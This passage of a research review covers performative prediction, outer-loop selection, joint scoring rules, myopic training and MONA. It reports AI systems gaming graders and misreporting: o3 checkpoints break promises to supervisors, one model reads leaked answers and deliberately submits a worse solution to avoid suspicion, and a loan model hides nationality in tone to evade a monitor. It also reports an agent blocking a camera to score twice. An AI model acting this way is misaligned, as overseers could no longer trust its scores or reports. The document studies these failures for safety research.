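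A network can also contain a search without acting on its result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network looks several moves ahead. In some puzzles, the right move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, appeared in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. So finding a search inside a forecaster wouldn't prove that the forecaster uses it to choose what to announce, and a forecaster that gives honest forecasts could still contain one.

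Both networks learned to choose moves, which are meant to change what happens next. They show that training can produce search, but they give little evidence of how often a network that only predicts would use search to choose its own outputs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence about goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested language models for *reward-seeking*, the extent to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain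 tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less.

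These results make the second step of Dai's argument more plausible than it looked in 2019. Hubinger expected things like graders to be too complicated to feature in a learned goal, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning. Caring about a grader's verdict is still very different from overwriting a memory location. The closest case that Højmark and colleagues mention comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and read them without changing them, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

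None of this is direct evidence about pure predictors. The o3 versions had been trained with rewards for completing tasks, and the tendency grew as this training continued, which suggests that the rewards caused it. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal. It shows that the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, but not whether the model chooses its outputs by comparing possible ones.

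A similar test could work on a forecaster, however. Researchers could teach two copies the same facts about how shoppers respond, but tell one to expect squared-error scoring and the other to expect logarithmic scoring. An honest forecaster would announce the same number in both cases, while one that searched for the best expected score would announce 80% under squared-error scoring and about 73% under logarithmic scoring.

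## Selection processes outside the gradient

A developer who blocks the influence term in every update still has to choose which trained models to keep. If they choose by results, this outer loop can favour a model for changing outcomes even though no gradient did.

Suppose a company runs separate shortage offices in many towns. As in the earlier example, an exaggerated forecast makes the supermarkets order extra stock, and training on weekly errors pulls each office back towards the honest 30%. But one office keeps alternating between 50% and 5%, perhaps because it takes very small training steps. This alternation gives it a lower average error than the others. If the company copies that office's network to every town at the end of the year, it spreads the exaggeration.

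Results are noisy, so this happens reliably only if influence brings a large gain. After 52 weekly forecasts, the exaggerating office would beat any particular honest one roughly 97% of the time. In the example where announcing 80% instead of 60% makes a shortage more likely, the expected gain is only 0.008, and the office announcing 80% would come out ahead about 58% of the time.

### Population-based training

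Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, automated this kind of selection. They wanted a better way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each gradient step that gradient descent doesn't learn by itself. Their method trains many networks in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains by gradient descent for a while, using its own hyperparameters.
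2. The software scores every learner.
3. Weak learners discard their weights and hyperparameters and copy those of stronger ones.
4. The software randomly changes the copied hyperparameters a little, and training resumes.

The score in step 2 can differ from the loss that gradient descent lowers, and it needn't be differentiable. In a small example from Jaderberg and colleagues, the score is 1.2 minus the squares of two numbers, which both start at 0.9. Gradient descent changes only the first number in one learner and only the second in the other. If they train separately, neither scores above about 0.4. If training also copies learners and changes their hyperparameters, one learner can bring the first number to zero, and its copy can then reduce the second.

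This is useful when the gradient leaves out something the developer wants. It is a problem when the developer left something out on purpose.

Krueger and colleagues used a version that replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% after every T updates. They point out that this gives the outer loop more control than ordinary hyperparameter tuning, because it selects many times in one training run and copies the weights themselves, so it can directly preserve weights that cause a shift in the data.

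### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In their simple supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

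If the learner predicts c for the second number, its expected squared error there is 1 + c². Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to that error and removes σ² from the error at the next step. A learner that always does this has a total error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 1 + σ² for an honest one, so it has a lower error whenever σ² is above 0.25. Krueger and colleagues don't give their value of σ², but if it were 1, the total error would fall from 2 to about 1.25.

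The gradient includes the added loss but not the reduction in loss, so it always pushes the second prediction back towards 0. Plain gradient descent passed the test, but when the researchers added population-based training, learners in large populations often predicted more than 0.5.

Population size matters because selection can only copy a behavior that some learner already has. If one learner in 50 happens to be above 0.5, a population of 10 will usually contain none, while a population of 1,000 will contain about 20.

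The interval between selections matters because gradient descent gradually removes the habit. Suppose each update closes 2% of the gap between the prediction and 0. A learner that starts out predicting 0.7 will predict 0.57 after ten updates, so selection can still favor and copy it. After 100 updates it will predict 0.09, and the advantage will be gone.

### A myopic learner and its past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

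| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now and 1 less at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner trains by policy gradients with a discount factor of zero, so each update counts only the current reward, and a properly myopic learner should defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is giving up reward now for more reward later.

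Krueger and colleagues found that the learners passed without an outer loop but often cooperated under population-based training, though only when populations were large and intervals were short. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

Surprisingly, learners cooperated even when the software selected after every step. In that case the outer loop compared rewards from only one step, so a longer time horizon couldn't explain the cooperation.

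### Longer horizons and correlated moves

Krueger and colleagues suggested two causes and tested each separately. One is that an outer loop can optimise over a longer horizon than the training inside it. To test this cause alone, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used policy gradients to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

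The other cause is correlation between a learner's present policy and its past moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its present reward tends to be higher. Selection based only on present reward can therefore favour cooperators.

In an example from their appendix, five learners have all been cooperating, and there are no gradient updates. Learner 1 then starts to defect, and after each step the best learner overwrites the worst. In the table, this continues until all five cooperate again.

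| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 overwrites 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 overwrites 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 2 |
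| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 2 |

Defection spreads at first because a new defector benefits from earlier cooperation. By step 3, both defectors are worse off because of their own previous moves, and selection starts to remove them.

To show that correlation alone is enough, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. This method averages the rewards from each action and takes the action with the higher average, except that here it acted at random 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats its last move tends to get the reward for defecting after defecting, which is −0.5, or for cooperating after cooperating, which is 0.

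In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. While it cooperated, its occasional random defections earned 0.5 and raised the average reward for defecting. Once defecting looked better, it switched, but each defection after the first earned −0.5, and cooperating soon looked better again.

In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, 10 failed, and some learners were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. To get these failures, the researchers had to start the learner as if it had just cooperated and give it an invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without this preparation, it always learned to defect. So Q-learning can fail but usually does not, even in a test designed to detect the failure.

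A shortage office could make the same mistake if it judged each forecast by its average past score. If the office mostly repeated its last forecast, extra stock would usually have been ordered the week before a 40% forecast, so 40% would look like the better forecast.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article they will click and puts it at the top. The user then becomes more interested in that topic. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how interested they were in the article.

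The experiment had 20 trials with 20 learners each, and used the same random starting points with and without population-based training. Every learner had its own copy of the site. In the runs with population-based training, the software replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps, without changing the hyperparameters.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

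A more accurate recommender might cause more change simply because it keeps showing people what they already like, so the researchers compared the two kinds of training at equal accuracy. Selection caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only above 60% accuracy. They interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals. The pattern held as long as the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

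*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed the score used for selection. One version scored each recommender as if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start. A recommender then gets no credit in the outer loop for making its users' tastes more predictable, which is roughly the effect a stop-gradient has on an update.

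Users' interests drifted less under the corrected score, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. So selection for influence had caused some of the original drift, and the rest came from accurate recommendations and the way users respond to them. The corrected score requires knowing what users would have clicked if their interests hadn't changed. A simulation can calculate that, but a real news site would have to estimate it.

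### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

In the supervised-learning test, a learner that predicts more than 0.5 still incurs the extra 0.25, but another learner now gets the easier step. Predicting above 0.5 therefore improves the other learner's score and makes the first learner more likely to be overwritten.

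With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning runs, swapping kept cooperation from becoming the more common move.

In the news recommender, swapping had no clear effect on the amount of drift under population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site gradually acquire different users, so the best recommendations for one copy are no longer the best for another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* found that swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

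A forecaster may have no other environment to move to. The company with offices in many towns could send each network to a different town every week, so that any extra stock would benefit the network that replaced it. A government that publishes one national forecast could not do this, because it has only one country.

### Which present practices act as outer loops

Developers still use population-based training. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter model. Eight learners trained for 66 hours and copied each other's weights. Networks that started from the same settings but trained independently did worse. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) is a theoretical study of the method that includes a reinforcement-learning experiment with 500 networks.

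Selection outside the gradient creates an incentive to influence outcomes only when the developer scores models on outcomes they could affect, rather than on questions whose answers are already fixed.

Choosing even a single setting by its live results can reward influence on outcomes. Suppose the shortage office trains its network with a stop-gradient to estimate the chance of a shortage, then multiplies the log-odds of that estimate by a factor k before publishing it. Forecasters sometimes do this to correct estimates that are too cautious. If the estimates are accurate and the staff choose k using old records, the best value is 1. If they instead try different values in live use, over enough weeks to tell them apart, they will settle on about 1.84. The network will then correctly estimate 68%, and the office will publish 80%. The office overstates the danger because doing so improves its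 score, even though the network's training did not reward influence.

Some research on performative prediction aims for this. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) treats the choice of model as a bandit problem, in which developers deploy models one after another to find the one with the lowest loss after people have reacted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that this approach doesn't require a convex loss, so it can work where guarantees for gradient methods fail.

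The search also doesn't require trying every model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that each deployment reveals the outcomes as well as the score, and developers can use those outcomes to estimate how untried models would do. Suppose the shortage office has published 60% for a long time and knows that the response function is never steeper than 0.4. A forecast of 30% would have an expected error of at least 0.282, which is worse than the current 0.240, so the office doesn't need to try it. A forecast of 80% could have an expected error from 0.232 to 0.328, so the office would have to publish it to find out whether it does better.

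An office that doesn't want to select for influence can stop before that last step and score every candidate on the same recorded weeks, in which it published 60% and shortages occurred 60% of the time. On those records, a forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.240 and a forecast of 80% has an expected error of 0.280, so the accurate forecast scores better. This method doesn't help to choose between fixed points. If a newspaper has been announcing a 90% chance of a bank run, a network that announces 90% will score best on its records.

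The same distinction applies to checkpoints, the versions of a network that developers save during training. Comparing checkpoints on old questions does not reward them for influencing outcomes. But companies often test two versions of a product by giving each to a different group of users and keeping the one with better results. Each version then has its own audience, as in the simulated news site, and gets the full benefit of making that audience more predictable.

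*Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition, alongside population-based training, as a pressure that could favour influence without any gradient passing through the outcome. The effect of competition depends on whether the competitors share an outcome. If two companies forecast the same election, one that makes the result more predictable also helps its rival. *Joint Scoring Rules* uses this in its proposed remedy, which rewards each expert with the difference between its own score and the average score of its rivals. When experts give predictions for each action a client might take, this removes their incentive to steer the client towards an action with a predictable outcome.

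When competing predictors serve separate customers, one that makes its own outcomes more predictable doesn't share the gain with its rivals. Suppose two companies sell tools that predict which patients will return to hospital, and other hospitals buy whichever tool has the better record. A tool that makes its own hospital's patients more predictable will win customers. Even when competitors predict the same outcome, one can still gain by causing an event that its rivals gave a low probability, as in Demski's example of the diagnostic log.

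Automated research on training methods could also restore the incentive. For example, an AI system might edit a forecaster's training code, run each new version on live questions and keep the changes that improve the score. One change might replace GRPO's group average with a learned estimate of the score. This would look like a routine improvement, but it would bring back the influence term if the office publishes its forecasts.

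There appear to be no replications from 2025 or 2026 of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, and no measurements of the effect in a forecaster that people use. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report the nearest recent result in *MONA*, though it doesn't involve an outer loop. They trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. Training was myopic, but the rewritten application also earned a rating for how useful it would be in the decision.

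When another language model rated the text directly, myopic training prevented the trained model from secretly using nationality. In another version, a frozen copy of the decision-maker processed the text, and the rating depended on how good the copy's decision was. The trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text, which changed the copy's decisions. So a myopic learner can still learn to exploit later effects if its immediate score is calculated from them.

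It's unclear how much a realistic outer loop could teach a large network. The learners in the two small tests adjusted only one or two numbers, so chance variation could easily produce the behaviour that selection then favoured. Picking the best of eight models conveys at most three bits of information, and a hundred such choices convey at most 300, while a large network has billions of weights. Three hundred bits are plenty to set a sharpening factor or preserve an accidental habit of exaggerating, but probably far too few to build a complicated scheme for steering supermarkets from scratch. But if one of the eight models already contained an inner search for high-scoring forecasts, the outer loop would only have to pick that model.

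## Experiments that block part of the gradient

Krueger and colleagues' two simplest tests used tiny learners. Other researchers have blocked part of the gradient in neural networks, including language models, and compared the results with those of ordinary training. Their experiments blocked three routes: from a prediction to its reader's decision, from later words in a text to earlier computation, and from later rewards to earlier actions.

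### When the reader makes a decision

As an earlier example showed, an expert who advises a client on two projects can gain by lying about one of them. Suppose project A would succeed with probability 50% and project B with probability 25%, and the client funds whichever looks better. If the expert is honest, the client funds A and the expert's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the expert says that A has only a 20% chance, the client funds B, so the lie about A is never tested, and the expected score rises to −0.562.

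This version comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single expert advises a client who always takes the best-looking option. A symmetric rule doesn't favour one outcome over another. An asymmetric rule could pay the expert more when projects succeed, but then the client would have to specify the value of every possible outcome. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a solution that keeps the rule symmetric.

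Hudson is interested in forecasts of this kind, which give a separate prediction for each action the reader might take, because they can be accurate where a single forecast can't. For example, a hospital might give extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70% makes the real risk 20% and any other forecast makes it 90%. A learner with a stop-gradient goes back and forth across the 70% line. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care.

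A pair of forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, is accurate whatever the hospital does. But a predictor that optimizes its score has an incentive to misreport the second number. If it forecasts a risk above 90% with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor's expected squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09.

### Two experts in competition

Hudson's solution is the relative score described earlier. With two or more experts, expert i receives

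Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other experts,

where s is an ordinary proper score, pᵢ is expert i's forecast for the action the client took, and q is the true probability. The competition is zero-sum, so an expert gains nothing by steering the client towards a more predictable outcome.

The table applies this to projects A and B. The last two columns add an honest rival, and the client believes whichever forecast is more favourable for each project.

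| Expert's forecasts | Project funded, expert alone | Expected score, expert alone | Project funded, with rival | Expected score relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% (honest) | A | −0.693 | A | 0 |
| A 20%, B 25% | B | −0.562 | A | −0.223 |
| A 50%, B 60% | B | −0.815 | B | −0.253 |

Two dishonest experts can't rely on each other either. If both say that A has a 20% chance, the client funds B and both score zero. Either expert could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A, because the client would then fund A and the other expert's forecast would be wrong.

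Hudson proves that this holds for any number of actions and outcomes. With two or more experts who know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the client takes the action they would have chosen if they had known those probabilities too. The client can also average the forecasts instead of ignoring the less favourable ones, but the proof then covers only two experts.

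Experts have no reason to lie about actions the client doesn't take, but no strong reason to be accurate about them either. A client who wants accurate forecasts of these actions as well can sometimes choose an action at random. With a single expert, this works only if every action, even a terrible one, has some chance of being chosen. If several experts compete, the client can draw only from actions they would be willing to take.

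Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can do this, and concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident. However, GRPO comes close, because when all the forecasts in a group share an outcome, their scores relative to the group's average equal the zero-sum scores multiplied by a constant.

The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes the experts know the same things. If the rival knows nothing and always predicts 50%, its expected logarithmic score is −0.693 whatever the client does, so subtracting that score doesn't change which action the expert wants the client to take.

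### Training with the decision blocked

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised network set the true probabilities, and another network learned to predict them. A simulated client with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best, but sometimes others. The client's choice was differentiable, so the gradient in ordinary training included the prediction's influence on that choice.

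Let D(a) be the probability that the client chooses action a, and s(a) the expected score of the forecast for a if they do. The gradient of the total expected score is

Σ D(a) ∇s(a) + Σ s(a) ∇D(a).

The first sum improves the forecasts, and the second changes what the client does. In the hospital example, the second sum would train the predictor to exaggerate the danger of extra care.

When Hudson left both sums in, the network got the best scores of all on the actions that the client actually took. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving at about that point. The problem reinforces itself, because a bad forecast for an action creates an incentive to steer the client away from that action. If the network forecasts 20% for project A, its expected score is −0.916 when the client funds A, compared with −0.562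 for B. Lowering the forecast to 10% makes the client even less likely to fund A, but it also lowers the expected score for A to −1.204, which strengthens the incentive to avoid A.

Hudson compared this with two zero-sum versions. One scored the network against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, and scored each against the other. Both versions became more accurate about all the actions, and their clients got better results throughout training. The findings hardly changed with the squared-error score, with more than two predictors, or with a network first trained on historical data.

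### Why manipulation is slow to unlearn

Hudson's other experiment retrained a network that had already learned to manipulate the client. One version removed the gradient through the client's choice, leaving only the first sum, Σ D(a) ∇s(a). Other versions used the two zero-sum methods.

Removing the gradient reduced the manipulation, but more slowly than competition between two different forecasts did, and the network ended up less accurate. A likely reason is that the formula multiplies each correction by D(a), the chance that the client chooses the action, which the false forecast has made small. The stop-gradient removes the incentive to misreport, but the client still believes the old forecast and so rarely chooses the action that would produce the evidence to correct it.

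For example, suppose each result for project A closes 2% of the gap between the forecast and the truth. If the client always funded A, halving the gap would take about 34 decisions. If the forecast of 20% leads the client to fund A only once in 100 decisions, halving the gap would take about 3,400 decisions at that rate. The client would fund A more often as the forecast improved, so later progress would be faster. If the client never funds a project that looks worse, as in Othman and Sandholm's example, a network trained only on the projects the client funds will never correct its forecast for A.

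Competing against an identical copy doesn't help with this. The difference between the two scores is always zero, so the second sum is zero and the gradient is almost the same as with the stop-gradient. Competition can help when the two forecasts differ. If one forecast for A is 20% and the other is 25%, the more accurate one has a relative score of about +0.08 whenever the client funds A. It therefore gains if the client funds A more often, and training raises it. Hudson suggests this explanation tentatively. The earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* instead suggested that the network improved faster because the client chose a wider range of actions.

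The advantage of two different forecasts is not firmly established. They did significantly better than removing the gradient but not significantly better than the identical copy, even though the latter two methods follow nearly the same gradient.

A developer might avoid the slow correction by retraining on records from before the manipulation started, as long as clients chose the neglected actions fairly often in that period. Blocking the influence term from the beginning would be better still, because a predictor that has been in live use with the full gradient for some time may keep its distorted forecasts long after the developer adds a stop-gradient.

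### Later words in the same text

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. At each position it computes numbers called hidden states, which it can use at every later position. In ordinary training, an error at a later position also changes how the model computes the earlier hidden states. Training can therefore reward computation at one position that is useful only at a later one.

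Researchers already knew that hidden states contain some information about words further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considered two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things it will need later, even though they don't help with the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

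To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained models with a stop-gradient on the hidden states from earlier positions. Let ℓ(j) be the loss at position j, and let ∇ᵢ ℓ(j) be its gradient with respect to the weights as used at position i. Ordinary training follows the sum of ∇ᵢ ℓ(j) over all positions i and all j ≥ i. Myopic training keeps only the terms where j = i. The model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts how it computes them to reduce later losses.

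The *myopia gap* is the best myopic model's loss minus the best ordinary model's loss. A large gap means that good predictions require pre-caching, and a small one means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

The goal of myopic training is very similar to a performatively stable prediction. A myopic model's weights are the best ones for the present position when the hidden states that the same weights produced earlier are held fixed. Wu and colleagues also prove a similar convergence result. Small steps lead to such a point if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and present computation affects it sufficiently more than past computation does, but the loss of a real language model isn't convex.

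### How much language models prepare for later words

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which it helps to prepare for later answers. At each position, the model receives a random number x. With probability p, the correct answer is the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers; otherwise it is the current x. A two-layer model can do this well if it computes sin(10x) as soon as each number arrives, although that is useless for the current answer. If it doesn't compute them in advance, it has to compute ten sines at once.

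The table gives the loss of each model divided by p. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26.

| Chance p that an answer needs earlier numbers | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned to compute sin(10x) in advance, and Wu and colleagues could read its value from the models' first layer. The ordinary models did this even when p was 1%, which means there was about a 90% chance that none of the next ten answers would depend on that value. The myopic models did little better than always answering zero.

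The result was very different for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained small language models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where all its computation could go toward predicting the next token, but worse later on.

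They also measured how much accuracy the ordinary model lost by preparing for later tokens. They trained a second model that could read the ordinary model's hidden states and had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so GPT-2 seems to lose very little accuracy on each token by preparing for later ones.

Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million passages. From 70 million parameters upwards, the performance gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. However, the models had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from disrupting existing computations that mattered more in larger models, rather than from preparation being more useful in them. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which limits how much preparation could help.

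In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the internal computations of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found clearer signs of planning. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, representations of possible final words for the second line were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is more direct evidence of planning than a myopia gap, because changing the plan changed the text. The experiment doesn't show which part of training produced the planning, since Claude's training included more than next-word prediction.

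The experiments by Wu and colleagues test myopic computation. They don't test influence on outcomes, because the training text is fixed and a model can't make later words easier to predict by mispredicting the current one. The equivalent in the shortage example is an office that spends part of this week's working hours preparing next week's forecast, while the supermarkets never hear either forecast.

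These experiments are still relevant to claims about myopia. In ordinary training, errors at later tokens in a passage change the model's computation at earlier tokens. A model can therefore learn to look ahead on text it can't affect, and use the same ability when it writes the text. People often describe language models as trained to predict one token at a time, which wrongly suggests that training adjusts each prediction only for its own error.

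### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues studied AI agents that take several actions in a row. Such an agent can learn *multi-step reward hacking*, in which early actions set up a high reward later in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their training method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of crediting an action with all the rewards that follow it, MONA credits action i only with

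rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action led to. An agent can then learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that already look helpful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, provided the approval doesn't depend on them. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look good.

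In Farquhar and colleagues' first test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that would pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, and the reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if the problem was to count items in a list, it could test only an empty list and then submit a program that always returned zero. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. They repeated each kind of training ten times with different random starting points.

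Farquhar and colleagues' second test was the loan task described earlier, in which a model must decide without using the applicant's nationality. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, but the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

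In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone, so the penalty didn't cause the concealment. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, which affected the responses it tried during training.

### A camera and two boxes

The third test used a simple grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for twice the reward. Blocking the camera earns nothing at the time and takes an extra step, so only an agent that gets credit for later rewards has a reason to do it. The approval came from calculating how well each position would turn out for someone who then did the task properly.

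Agents that gave weight to only a few future steps did the task as intended, while those with longer horizons blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to finish the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculated approval with approval that the software learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The table compares the best of these runs with results for a neural network from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

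| | Ordinary training | MONA, calculated approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera to score twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The agent trained with learned approval didn't cheat, but it mostly failed at the task, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat. The run was also hundreds of times shorter than the others, so it doesn't show whether learned approval would still prevent cheating with enough training.

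### How far the overseer explains the results

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the programming model didn't also write trivial tests under MONA, since trivial tests are correct and should earn full reward. Lindner answered that the language model judging the tests probably gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thought the bias was realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten trivial tests odd.

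MONA removed the reward for setting up an easy second step, but the overseer's preferences probably helped keep the tests thorough. Without those preferences, myopic training would have rewarded trivial and thorough tests equally, and the result would have depended on which kind the model already tended to write.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the right answer for each of its own tests, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long programs. They argue that cheating is easier to detect when it has to fit into one step.

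Approval is most likely to fail when the overseer can foresee that an action will produce a good-looking result but not how. Filan gave the example of an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a company, whose methods the overseer can't predict. The overseer may approve because the company will probably make money, and so reward whatever the company does to make it. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar point about prediction markets. If an overseer used a market to estimate how well a rewritten loan application would work, traders might notice the nationality hidden in it and bid up the price, and the overseer would reward the trick without understanding it.

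### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably have prevented AlphaGo from learning it.

How much this matters depends on the overseer. If the approval perfectly estimated how well the best possible strategy would do from each position, MONA would find that strategy. If it instead estimates how well a particular expert would do, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Lindner expects the agent to do considerably better in practice, because people can often recognise a good research idea that they wouldn't have had themselves.

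Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program using approval from a strong amateur player, to see how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea, but nobody had tried it at the time of the interview. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of that time, because developers could still notice and correct most cheating in other ways.

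Another experiment with MONA was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes signalled their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to competing. Because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

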